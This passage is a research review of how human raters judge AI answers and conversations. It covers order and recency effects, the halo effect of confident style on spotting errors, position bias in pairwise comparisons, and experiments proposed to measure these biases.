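Giving an intermediate rating can also change the next one. In earlier experiments, White and colleagues showed people a positive item followed by a negative one, such as two smartphone advertisements. People rated the second item more negatively if they had also rated the first. When the negative item came first, rating it made the second rating more positive. White and colleagues then found a similar effect in four experiments with workplace opinion surveys, which had 868 participants in total.

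It is hard to say what result would refute the model for end-of-sequence judgment. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), physicians thought a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, less likely when they read about the patient's history of lung cancer at the end of the case, whether they gave one estimate or several. The paper counts this as evidence against the model, which it says predicts primacy when people judge only at the end. But if a medical case counts as complex, the model predicts recency. Without a firm rule for when a task becomes complex, either result can fit the model. Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, reviewed the model's use in accounting research and also found mixed results. They note that most studies look at one factor at a time and ignore how factors interact.

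Long series haven't followed the predictions either. In three experiments by Pinsker (2011), people read up to 40 items of company news, all good or all bad. The model predicts that early items will weigh more because attention flags, but Pinsker found recency in every condition. With 40 items, it was stronger when people read the items one at a time than when they saw them all together. Pinsker suggests that investors who actively look for information may not lose attention as the model assumes. But a rater who has to read to the end for pay may be less engaged than someone deciding about an investment, and could behave more like the students listening to numbers.

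Pinsker's result also shows that order can matter when all the evidence points the same way. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) describe an experiment in which the same people judged several pairs of items. The size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart the two items were in value, whether or not they pointed in the same direction. They say this contradicts earlier theory, but the estimation version of the equations produces such an effect. Starting from 0.5 with full sensitivity, items worth 0.6 and 0.9 lead to 0.71 if the better one comes last and 0.63 if it comes first. A report whose passages are all good can therefore still gain from ending on its best one.

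### Experience and training

Expertise does little to prevent order effects. The 1996 study found recency effects in both more and less experienced physicians. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision* that order affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, who were instead influenced by what the client wanted. Hiring expert raters may improve ratings in other ways, but these studies give no reason to expect it to remove order effects.

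Training didn't remove order effects either. In a 1993 study, Tubbs and colleagues trained people to understand the task as fully as possible and to assess evidence better, and still found significant recency. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) tested practice with feedback. In three experiments, people classified aircraft as hostile or commercial from two clues, the route and an identification signal, and learned from many examples how far to trust each clue. The order of the clues still affected their beliefs, generally as Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts.

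Both methods improved people's knowledge of how much each item was worth. But in the model, recency comes from the updating step, so someone who values every item perfectly will still show it. Teaching raters what a good citation or a sound argument looks like may therefore help them judge single passages more accurately without evening out how much weight they give each position. Training could instead target how raters combine their judgments, for example by having them review their notes on every section before scoring. None of these studies tested that.

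### A rater with a long report

The model makes no clear prediction for a rater who reads a long, complicated report of mixed quality and gives it one score at the end, because the report's complexity favours recency and its length favours primacy. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast the rater's adjustments shrink. The table gives the position weights for six equally important passages, with the first passage as the anchor and the contrast effect left out for simplicity.

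| How far each later passage moves the rating | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% of the way | 17% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |
| 1/2 of the way, then 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 30% of the way, then a third less each time | 42% | 18% | 15% | 11% | 8% | 6% |

A reader weights every passage equally only if their adjustments shrink at exactly the right rate. A reader who stays as responsive at the end as at the start gives the last passage nearly twice an equal share of the weight and the second passage less than half of one. If attention falls off quickly, the opening dominates. In the first row, the opening also carries more weight than any of the next three passages, so a reader can overweight both ends of the same report.

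It is also unclear what counts as an item. A report with six sections is a short series if the rater forms a view of each section, but a long one if the rater judges every paragraph. Even the eight pieces of evidence in Qiao and Lagnado's case counted as a short series by Hogarth and Einhorn's standard. The anchor could be either the rater's expectations of AI writing or the report's first paragraph.

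The choice between evaluation and estimation also matters. A thumbs up or down may lead raters to evaluate, treating passages as points for or against, while a score from 1 to 5 is closer to estimation. In evaluation mode, every extra good passage raises the rating, even if it is only mildly good. If a rater starts at 0.5 with full sensitivity, five passages worth +0.1 each bring the belief to about 0.70, and twenty bring it to about 0.94. In estimation mode, a run of passages of equal value cannot take the rating above that value. The model therefore allows length to have a large effect in evaluation mode, in contrast to the duration neglect found with remembered pain.

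For attentive raters, recency seems somewhat more likely than primacy. People who judged detailed professional material only at the end usually showed recency or no order effect. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites another experiment, by Schreiner and colleagues, in which people judging a sequence of evidence often gave the latest outcome disproportionate weight. Raters who skim are more likely to show primacy, because they resemble Hendrick and Costantini's students, whose attention probably slackened. These predictions come from other tasks, and the size of any effect on ratings of AI reports could be quite different. The prediction of recency is firmer for conversations in which users rate every turn, because they are then judging step by step. An overall score given afterwards should lean towards the last few turns.

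## Which parts of a conversation or long answer drive its rating

A few researchers have measured position weights on AI systems directly, all of them in conversations. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers play an assigned character and chat with a bot. Each conversation opened with a fixed "Hi!" and ended after six messages from each side. After every reply, the worker marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end, the worker scored the bot from 1 to 5 on three similar questions. Smith and colleagues averaged the three marks for each turn and the three final scores, then fitted a regression:

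$$R = c + b_1 m_1 + b_2 m_2 + \dots + b_6 m_6 + \text{error}$$

Here *R* is the final score, *mᵢ* is the mark for turn *i*, and *bᵢ* estimates how much the final score rises when that turn's mark improves and the other marks stay the same. The coefficients were generally larger for later turns. Smith and colleagues suggest that workers may remember the most recent turns more strongly when they choose a final score. The belief-adjustment model also predicts a recency effect here.

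The sample was small, averaging 68 final scores for each of four bots. If the six marks were uncorrelated, mattered equally and together explained 30% of the variation in final scores, each standardised coefficient would be about 0.22. The margin of error would be about ±0.21 for a single bot and ±0.10 for all four together. The pooled data could therefore show a strong trend across turns, but one bot's data could hardly show any.

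Pooling causes a different problem, because the bots differed more as the conversations went on. On the preference question, the weakest bot's replies succeeded 67% of the time at turn 1 and 46% at turn 6, while the strongest bot stayed between 67% and 72%. The weakest bot also had the lowest final score, at 3.30 against 4.19. Final scores probably also reflect faults that no single mark captures, such as contradictions between turns. Because late marks distinguish the bots better, they would partly stand in for those faults, which would increase their coefficients.

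### Late turns in some studies, early turns in another

*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) also found that success in the final turn had more weight in a conversation's overall score than the turns before it. The study used 40 conversations in which one person asks for film recommendations and another, standing in for an AI system, suggests films. Five crowdworkers judged each conversation. They rated three hand-picked replies for relevance and interest, then moved to a new page, where they scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5 and could not go back.

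Siro and colleagues don't say how much more, but the workers' comments support the finding. About 11% mentioned success in the last exchange, and one worker wrote that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end". Even among conversations that workers rated inefficient, meaning that no suitable suggestion came within the first three exchanges, 64% counted as satisfactory overall.

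Ratings from users of Amazon's Alexa also suggest that the later part of a conversation matters more. Larionov, Kaden and colleagues (2018), in *Tartan*, built a chatbot for a university competition and trained a model on 15,576 rated conversations to predict users' scores from 1 to 5. The model's root-mean-square error was 1.04 points with the whole conversation, 1.24 with only the second half and 1.44 with only the first. But Larionov and colleagues point out that when a conversation breaks down and the user gives up, the breakdown necessarily comes at the end. The first halves also followed a more fixed script, which may have made them less useful for prediction.

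Larionov and colleagues also compared two kinds of ending. When Amazon's software detected that a user wanted to leave, it ended the conversation immediately, but when the chatbot detected this, it asked whether the user wanted to stop and then said a friendly goodbye. Users rated the conversations with a goodbye 11% higher. Larionov and colleagues attribute the difference to the goodbye because the two groups otherwise looked similar. However, the user's words determined which ending they got, and people who say "stop" outright may already be less happy than people who hint.

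Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found the opposite pattern. In conversational search, a user asks questions and a system looks up the answers. The researchers thought existing systems weren't good enough, so 25 people played the system while 51 users brought questions of their own. This produced 1,131 conversations. After each one, the user went back through it, scored each turn for satisfaction and then scored the whole. Chu and colleagues predicted the overall score from a weighted sum of the turn scores. With the weights normalised to add up to 1, turn *t* of *n* has the weight

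$$w_t = \lambda\,\frac{\exp\left(a(t-\tau)^2\right)}{\sum_{u=1}^{n}\exp\left(a(u-\tau)^2\right)} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{n}$$

The weights can rise through the conversation, fall, or change direction partway, depending on *a* and τ. The parameter λ sets how far they depart from equal weights. The predictions were best when early turns had the most weight.

The advantage was tiny, though. Chu and colleagues tested how often each set of weights identified which of two conversations the same user had found more satisfying. A plain average of the user's turn scores was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the position-weighted version. That is about nine more correct answers in a test set of 767 pairs, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

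| Study | Conversation | Who judged it | Method | Heaviest turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Small talk with a bot, 6 replies | The person chatting, who marked replies along the way | A separate coefficient for each turn | Late |
| Siro and colleagues | Film recommendations, 3 selected replies | Outside raters | Comparison of the selected turns | Last |
| Chu and colleagues | Search questions, about 3 replies | The person asking, after the conversation | One curve for all conversations | Early |

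Differences between raters don't explain the conflict well, because participants rated their own conversations in both the small-talk and the search studies, which disagree. Marking turns during the conversation may have encouraged recency in the small-talk study, but the film raters marked turns from a finished transcript and still gave more weight to the end. The statistical methods differ too. Estimating six free coefficients requires a lot of data, while the accuracy test in the search study isn't very sensitive to the weights, because most weighted averages rank most pairs of conversations the same way.

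A more likely explanation is that the important content came at different points in the three studies, and the turns containing it carried the most weight. Small talk begins with greetings, which Smith and colleagues say give workers little to judge. A film recommendation succeeds when the user accepts a film, usually near the end. A search conversation opens with the question the user came to ask and often moves on to follow-up questions or thanks. When there are only about three replies, a closing "my pleasure to help you" makes up a third of them.

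### Why these regressions cannot show a bias

A regression of this kind can at best estimate the position weights *wᵢ*, not the weights *vᵢ* that the turns should have. A film recommender that succeeds on its last attempt has done its job, so a rater who gives that attempt most of the weight may be judging correctly.

The regressions may not estimate *wᵢ* correctly either, because in the small-talk and film studies the same person gave both the turn marks and the final score. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that collecting both in one interface may have affected the correlation between them. A person's mood can also influence both. Alexa users who told the chatbot they were in a great mood rated their conversations over 1.4 points higher, on average, than those who said they were unhappy.

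A shared mood would raise all the coefficients, but another effect would raise the late ones in particular. Suppose a conversation has two turns of quality *q*₁ and *q*₂, and the rater's final score is their plain average. The first mark is simply *q*₁. By the second turn, the rater has an impression of the conversation so far, and the second mark is half *q*₂ and half that impression, which is the average of the two turns. Then

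$$m_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}q_1 + \tfrac{3}{4}q_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}q_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}q_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}m_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}m_2$$

The regression gives the second turn twice the weight of the first, although this rater weights them equally. It overestimates the second turn's weight because the mark for that turn already partly reflects the first turn.

Some rating schemes build this overlap in deliberately. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019) describes an older scheme in which annotators rate each turn while tracking the quality of the conversation so far. The paper replaces it with a scheme in which annotators see the full conversation but judge only the current response. In a trial with Alexa, the new marks correlated at 0.76 with users' own turn ratings, while the older scheme's marks correlated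 at 0.32 with users' running judgments of the conversation. A regression on the new marks would be easier to interpret.

It would also help to have different people rate the turns and the whole conversations, and Chu and colleagues have such data. When outside annotators scored the turns, the plain average of their scores identified the conversation the user preferred 66.5% of the time, compared with 86.6% when the users scored the turns themselves. Weighting the turns by position raised the outside annotators' figure to 68.0%. Some of the drop occurs because outsiders can miss what the user wanted. But the close fit with users' own scores probably comes partly from the same person rating both the turns and the conversation.

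### Moving the same failure

A cleaner approach keeps the content fixed and changes only its position. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, come closest to this. They randomly assigned 257 people to use a banking chatbot that failed on the first, second or third of three tasks, or on none. Within each of two sets of tasks, the chatbot always failed on the same task, such as a request about an unknown transaction. When it failed, it always misunderstood the request, asked the person to rephrase it and then gave up. Afterwards, people rated how much they could depend on the chatbot for customer service in general.

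Følstad and colleagues randomly assigned when a chatbot would fail at a task. Later failures led to lower overall trust, and because the timing was random, neither the users' moods nor the content of the failed task can explain the difference. Users' trust in the chatbot for a particular task recovered if it succeeded at the next one.

It is harder to say whether this is a bias. Someone whose last request failed has some reason to expect the next one to fail, while someone who saw the chatbot recover has evidence that it can. A finished report doesn't change in this way, so a rater has less reason to give an error on the last page more weight than one on the first. Participants in the experiment also answered questions after every task, which tends to strengthen recency effects, and the chatbot followed scripts instead of using a language model.

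Good and bad endings may have different effects. In *Which Moments Matter Most*, Blečić (2024) ran three experiments in which people judged imagined encounters with a service business. Bad incidents at the end disproportionately affected overall evaluations, but only among people with a heightened sense of control over the situation. Good incidents at the end had no such effect. If this carries over to AI reports, a mistake in the conclusion would lower ratings more than an excellent conclusion would raise them. However, cheerful final screens raised ratings of the vocabulary app, so good endings may matter too, and an experiment on reports should test both.

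### What researchers have measured on newer models

The largest bot in Smith and colleagues' study had 2.7 billion parameters, and people played the systems in the film and search studies. Studies of more recent language models provide more evidence about striking moments than about position. In *SENSE-7* (2025), users rated the empathy of chatbots, including one based on GPT-4, after each turn of 695 conversations and again at the end. Conversations averaged ten turns, but those with at least one poor turn got much lower final ratings (an effect size of 1.14 standard deviations). The worst moment may count for more than its share, but the difference could also arise because strict raters give both more poor marks and lower final scores. Conversations with a poor turn were also about two turns longer.

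A good moment may have a similar effect. Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026), in *MemUse*, had 40 people talk to a diary companion running on GPT-4.1-mini for four months and rate each session from 1 to 7. In 48 of the sessions they analysed, the user referred back to an earlier conversation. Satisfaction, measured against the same user's other ratings, was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the companion picked up the reference than when it didn't (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.98). Giving the companion more memory made no difference to average satisfaction, perhaps because such moments came up in only about 3.5% of sessions.

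*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) predicts how happy people felt from the sentiment of the messages they wrote. A model with separate weights for the first, middle and last messages did better than one with equal weights. But this concerns the user's feelings, and a person can leave a conversation happier without thinking the answers were good. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, suggest that a few key turns may dominate the final experience. They used 6,474 assistant turns rated by the users themselves, but their aim was to predict each turn's score.

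Researchers have also begun to record how raters read. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people evaluating language-model answers and found that they read the answers they preferred differently from the others. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters used the mouse to uncover the text bit by bit. Raters who reread the responses tended to agree more with others, but longer reading times and paths were associated with lower agreement, apparently because the raters were unsure.

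*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded which character participants' gaze and cursor were on, about ten times a second, while they scored or compared answers from models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3. Records like these could show whether raters spend less time on the last third of a long answer than on the first. They can't show how much a passage counted once it was read, but they would help distinguish passages that raters skipped from passages they read and discounted.

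### An experiment that would settle the matter

No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 seems to have moved the same error, or the same excellent passage, to different places in one long AI response and asked people to rate the result. Researchers have done this with AI judges. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) planted errors at different depths in long texts and checked whether models noticed. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that false statements affected AI judges more at the start of a chain of reasoning than at the end. The researchers think people behave similarly, but they didn't test human raters.

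An experiment with human raters could use reports made of six self-contained sections, such as reviews of six suppliers, that can be reordered without breaking the argument. One section would come in three versions: ordinary, with a serious factual error, or with an outstanding piece of analysis. It would appear first, in the middle or last, which gives nine conditions. Each rater would see a given report in only one condition, chosen at random, and give it a single score from 1 to 5 after reading. The experiment would need several reports on different subjects so that the result didn't depend on one text.

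The outcome measure is what the error costs at each position *p*, compared with the ordinary version in the same place:

$$D_p = \bar{R}_{\text{ordinary},\,p} - \bar{R}_{\text{error},\,p} = w_p\,(q_{\text{ordinary}} - q_{\text{error}})$$

The second equality assumes that the overall rating is a weighted sum. Because the difference in quality is the same at every position, dividing the drop in rating at the end by the drop at the beginning gives the ratio of the two position weights. The same calculation for the outstanding version shows whether good passages follow the same pattern. A ratio other than 1 would be an order effect, which none of the regressions can establish.

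The experiment is feasible. If scores have a standard deviation of about 1, as in Smith and colleagues' study, about 350 ratings per condition, or 3,150 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting that an error lowers the score by 0.3 points more at the end than at the beginning. At the pace Lv and colleagues suggested to their raters, 10 to 15 minutes for two reports, the reading would take 260 to 390 hours.

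After giving their scores, raters could also mark any errors they had noticed, since a late error might lower the score only slightly just because they had stopped reading closely. A second group could rate each section as they read, to test whether doing so produces a recency effect. A one-page version of each report would test whether the effect grows with length. If raters who score only at the end penalized errors equally wherever they appeared, the late coefficients in the chatbot study would more likely reflect the turn-by-turn marking, or the content of the later turns, than a general tendency to overweight endings.

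## How one striking quality colours the ratings of others

The halo effect can distort a rater's judgment of a passage regardless of its position in the output. A rater who likes a report's confident tone may believe its figures more readily, and then rate the report as more accurate than it is.

### Officers and a lecturer

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920. He had found that when army officers rated their men on several qualities, they tended to rate each man as good on all of them or poor on all of them. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with those for character and 0.51 with those for physique. When eight judges rated the same men, the ratings for general ability as an officer correlated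 at 0.67 on average with those for flying ability, which is far more specialised. Thorndike thought such correlations were too high and too even to reflect the men's real qualities.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested the idea by filming two interviews with the same man, a Belgian who taught psychology in accented English. He was warm and respectful towards students in one interview, but in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students watched one of the interviews, which lasted about seven minutes, and rated how much they would like him as a teacher. They then rated his looks, mannerisms and accent from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating".

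The lecturer scored 5.48 for likability on an eight-point scale when he acted warm and 3.18 when he acted cold. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half liked his accent in the warm version, but the overwhelming majority found it irritating in the cold version. He might have smiled more when acting warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between versions. Silent interviews can't show whether his accent changed, so the accent result is less secure.

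Most of the students asked denied that liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version believed instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Similarly, a rater put off by the tone of an AI answer might sincerely believe that its facts were the problem. The written reasons that some developers collect with each choice may therefore not reveal a halo.

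Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of the effect, in which people guess at qualities they know little about, from a strong form, in which they misjudge qualities they can see for themselves. The weak form is enough to distort ratings of AI outputs. Raters can see at once whether a report is fluent, but they have to look up its figures to know whether they are right, and they can end up relying on a good impression instead of checking.

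### Why a high correlation doesn't prove a halo

Another possible explanation for Thorndike's correlations is that intelligent cadets really do make better leaders. Likewise, someone who understands a subject will often write about it both clearly and accurately. Researchers call a real link between qualities *true halo* and a link that exists only in the ratings *illusory halo*.

A small model shows why correlations can't separate the two. Let *a* be the accuracy of an answer and *s* its style, both measured in standard deviations. The rater judges style correctly but lets it leak into the accuracy rating:

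$$\hat{a} = (1-h)\,a + h\,s$$

If accuracy and style are unrelated, a rater with *h* = 0.4 gives accuracy and style ratings that correlate at 0.55, close to Thorndike's figures. A rater with no halo (*h* = 0) produces the same correlation if accuracy and style themselves correlate at 0.55. To tell the two raters apart, someone has to improve the style without changing the accuracy. One extra unit of style then raises the first rater's accuracy rating by 0.4 and leaves the second rater's unchanged. Nisbett and Wilson did the equivalent with their lecturer.

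Many studies instead look for statistical signs of halo in existing ratings. Eckes and Jin (2022) describe the usual signs as a high average correlation between criteria or a small spread in the scores each person receives. They note that more elaborate models often fail to give conclusive evidence too. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) recommends that applied researchers stop using such measures as outcomes because they mix true and illusory halo. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) adds the time raters take as another clue.

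Still, real links between qualities may explain less of the correlation between their ratings than one would expect. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated videotapes in which the real links varied widely, and only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations among their ratings. Solomonson and Lance (1997) found that a rater's general impression influenced all the rated qualities about equally, however closely those qualities were really related. If this also holds for AI outputs, five scores from one rater contain much less information than five independent opinions, which is a reason to have separate raters score separate qualities.

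### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured what an overall score captures before varying the style of AI answers. They collected 900 short texts that summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of online workers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

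A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it by 0.95 points, ignoring the requested format by 0.76, irrelevance by 0.60 and repetition by 0.53. A factual error lowered it by only 0.35 points, and misrepresenting information from the request by 0.21. The other four types, which included harmful content and bad grammar, were too rare to show a measurable effect.

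A small penalty for factual errors may be reasonable, since a reader may prefer a slightly wrong answer to a refusal. The true penalty may also be larger than estimated, because raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a standard measure of agreement), and random mistakes in the marks generally pull such estimates towards zero.

The first sign of a halo effect came from an attention check. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. The instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request, and pairing an answer with a different request doesn't make it contradict itself more often.

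In the second experiment, the models wrote 1,500 texts. Some had no style instruction, and for the rest, hidden instructions told the models to write assertively, cautiously, in simple words or in complex language. The researchers checked 300 of the texts for errors themselves. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Style of the answer | Online workers | Researchers | Workers' figure as a share of the researchers' |
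|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |

The workers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones. The researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but this reversal could be chance because they checked only about 60 texts in each style. There is stronger evidence that the workers missed more errors in the assertive answers. Their figure was 22 points below the researchers' for assertive answers and 5 points below for cautious ones, and the difference between these two gaps is about twice its standard error. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the workers reported.

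Some of the missed errors could be spotted without outside knowledge. The workers marked repetition in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. In answers written without a style instruction, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. This looks like the strong form of the halo effect, though the researchers' 10.5% is only about six texts.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, so the texts differed in content as well as tone. The researchers also knew what they expected to find, and acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. A better test would use the same claims written in two tones and checked by independent experts. Lack of time probably made the workers' ratings less reliable. They were supposed to look facts up, but the pay of £0.60 per pair of texts and the median of over £13 an hour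 imply that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, and complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise quality scores, or good answers may seem more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, the one model in the comparison trained with RLHF on its own outputs, was more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

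### What predicts choices between long answers

The texts in that study were at most about 300 words long. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) covers longer explanations and is much larger, drawing on 1.3 million choices between two answers to the same question. Judging by the sizes of the original datasets, well over 90% of these choices come from votes on comments that people posted on Reddit and Stack Exchange, so the dataset is mainly evidence about how people judge human writing.

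Jahan and colleagues scored a sample of 5,074 pairs of answers on nine features and trained a simple model to predict which answer people had preferred. It is in effect a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. It picked the preferred answer 68.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o, 68.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.4% for Llama 4 Scout, though newer AI judges may do better.

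Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41, conciseness at 0.17, use of examples at 0.12 and fluency at 0.09. Factuality had a weight of 0.05. If we take these weights at face value on a five-point scale, an answer one point more coherent than an otherwise equal answer wins 64% of the time, and one that is one point more factual wins 51% of the time.

The low weight for factuality may have causes other than indifference to facts. Software scored all nine features, and if it judged factuality less reliably than coherence, that weight would come out too low. A language model scored coherence, and its scores may contain a halo effect of their own. Relevance had a negative weight, −0.31. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers score well on relevance and then lose, but negative weights also appear when features overlap heavily. The low weight for factuality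 agrees with the finding that factual errors only slightly lower the ratings of AI texts, but both results could arise because raters don't notice errors or because they don't mind them.

Evidence on length is mixed. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer answers until they became repetitive. In the forum-based dataset, GPT-4o favoured longer answers more than people did. It picked the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with them.

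Length seems to matter little when raters check answers against a list of what they should contain. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave raters with relevant training a reference answer that experts had reviewed. The raters picked out its key points, looked for them in two answers, and chose the better answer or declared a tie, which took about seven minutes per pair. A rule based on length alone matched their choices 42.8% of the time in English and 52.6% in Chinese, while other human experts matched them 83.3% and 76.5% of the time. A coin toss would match 43% of choices if 14% of the pairs were ties. But no group judged the same pairs without a reference, so the weak effect of length could come from the answers the researchers selected rather than from the rating method.

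### First impressions and later passages

A halo can also produce an order effect if the opening of a report colours what follows, as Asch thought the first words of a description do. Suppose a rater reads six equally important passages and weights them equally, but each judgment after the first is 70% the passage itself and 30% the average of the judgments so far. The share that each passage really contributes to the overall rating is then:

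| 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 17% | 15% | 13% | 12% | 12% |

The first passage counts for nearly three times as much as the last, even though the rater reads every passage attentively and tries to treat them alike. If one passage deserves a 9 and the other five each deserve a 5, the report scores about 6.2 with the excellent passage first and 5.5 with it last. Rating each passage separately would not remove this kind of primacy, because the halo changes the separate judgments themselves.

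Hosking and colleagues suspect that first impressions explain why their raters found extra factual errors in irrelevant answers. They didn't test this, since those answers were irrelevant throughout. To test it directly, researchers could randomly assign raters a report with a polished or a clumsy opening, keeping the opening's claims and all later sections the same. The raters would then mark errors in the later sections. If those given the polished opening marked fewer errors, it must have changed how they read the rest, though perhaps only by leading them to skim. They could also mark more errors, because a good opening raises expectations and can make an ordinary passage look worse by contrast.

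### When style is part of quality

One objection is that good style is a real merit. A well-organised report is easier to use, and a reader who must act on an answer may be right to dislike one that is hedged throughout. Nearly a quarter of the answers written under the cautious instruction were refusals, which people had good reason to mark down.

But a rater can value style highly without letting it affect the accuracy rating. Suppose the designers of a rating task want accuracy to count for 70% of the overall score and style for 30%. If 40% of the accuracy rating really reflects style, as in the model above, accuracy counts for only 42% and style for 58%. Designers who care more about style can give it more weight, but the halo will still make it count for more than they intended.

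A better version of the objection is that style is evidence of accuracy. Careful writers tend to get their facts right, so a rater who can't check every claim might sensibly trust a careful-looking text. This works only while style and accuracy are correlated. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a one-sentence instruction made the answers sound more authoritative, but nothing in their check suggests that it made them more accurate.

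## Presentation order, long sessions and tired raters

Raters also read whole outputs one after another. When comparing two, they usually finish one before starting the other, and over a working day each new output follows dozens of earlier ones. Researchers have measured the effect of order within a pair several times, though mostly with short answers. They know much less about the effects of a long session.

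### Which of two outputs comes first

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) presents a large set of comparisons in which the response shown second won more often. Three to five paid annotators read each prompt with two AI responses, scored each response separately and then chose between them. Their combined verdict favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and the rest were ties.

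Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for this 5.1-point gap. Annotators may favour the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators didn't see the pairs in both orders, so we can't separate these explanations. The separate helpfulness scores have almost the same gap, with the second response ahead in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. We would expect this if the second responses really were better, but reading order could also have affected both kinds of rating.

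Showing each pair in both orders solves this problem. Leaving ties aside, let *F* be the share of pairs in which raters pick whichever output comes first both times, and *S* the share in which they pick whichever comes second both times. The lean towards the second position, meaning the percentage of choices for the second output minus the percentage for the first, is *S* − *F*. The share of verdicts that change with the order is *S* + *F*, which also includes pairs on which raters were guessing.

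In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) repeated 10% of their comparisons with the two answers swapped. Speakers of ten Indian languages judged answers of up to 300 words on a smartphone, taking about five minutes each time, and could declare a tie. Over 90% of the verdicts stayed the same after the swap, and neither position received noticeably more votes overall.

Crowdworkers were less consistent in the human part of CoBBLEr, a benchmark of biases in AI judges. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 75 people each judge 15 pairs of short answers in both orders, with no ties allowed. The workers had to open answer A before answer B. On average, they picked the same position both times in 20% of pairs, counting only the position with the stronger effect. Random choice would give about 25% for each position.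 If the workers picked the other position both times almost as often, they were mostly guessing and hardly favored either position, but if they almost never did, they favored one position by close to 20 points.

| Study | Order of each pair | Whose verdict counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One order only | Average of the three most similar ratings | Second response wins 41.6%, first wins 36.5% |
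| Watts and colleagues | Both orders for 10% of pairs | Majority of three, ties allowed | Over 90% of verdicts unchanged |
| Koo and colleagues | Both orders for every pair | Each worker separately, no ties | Same position both times in 20% of pairs, in the worse direction |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A 5-point lean requires *S* to exceed *F* by only 5 percentage points, which is possible even though fewer than 10% of verdicts changed in PARIKSHA. Majority voting also hides much of the inconsistency of individual raters. Suppose a rater picks the better answer 85% of the time, wherever it appears. Two such judgments of the same pair will conflict about a quarter of the time, but two majority verdicts, each from three such raters, will conflict only 11% of the time. The gap between PARIKSHA and CoBBLEr could therefore come mostly from how the researchers counted votes,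 even if position bias was the same in both.

### Adding position to the Bradley-Terry formula

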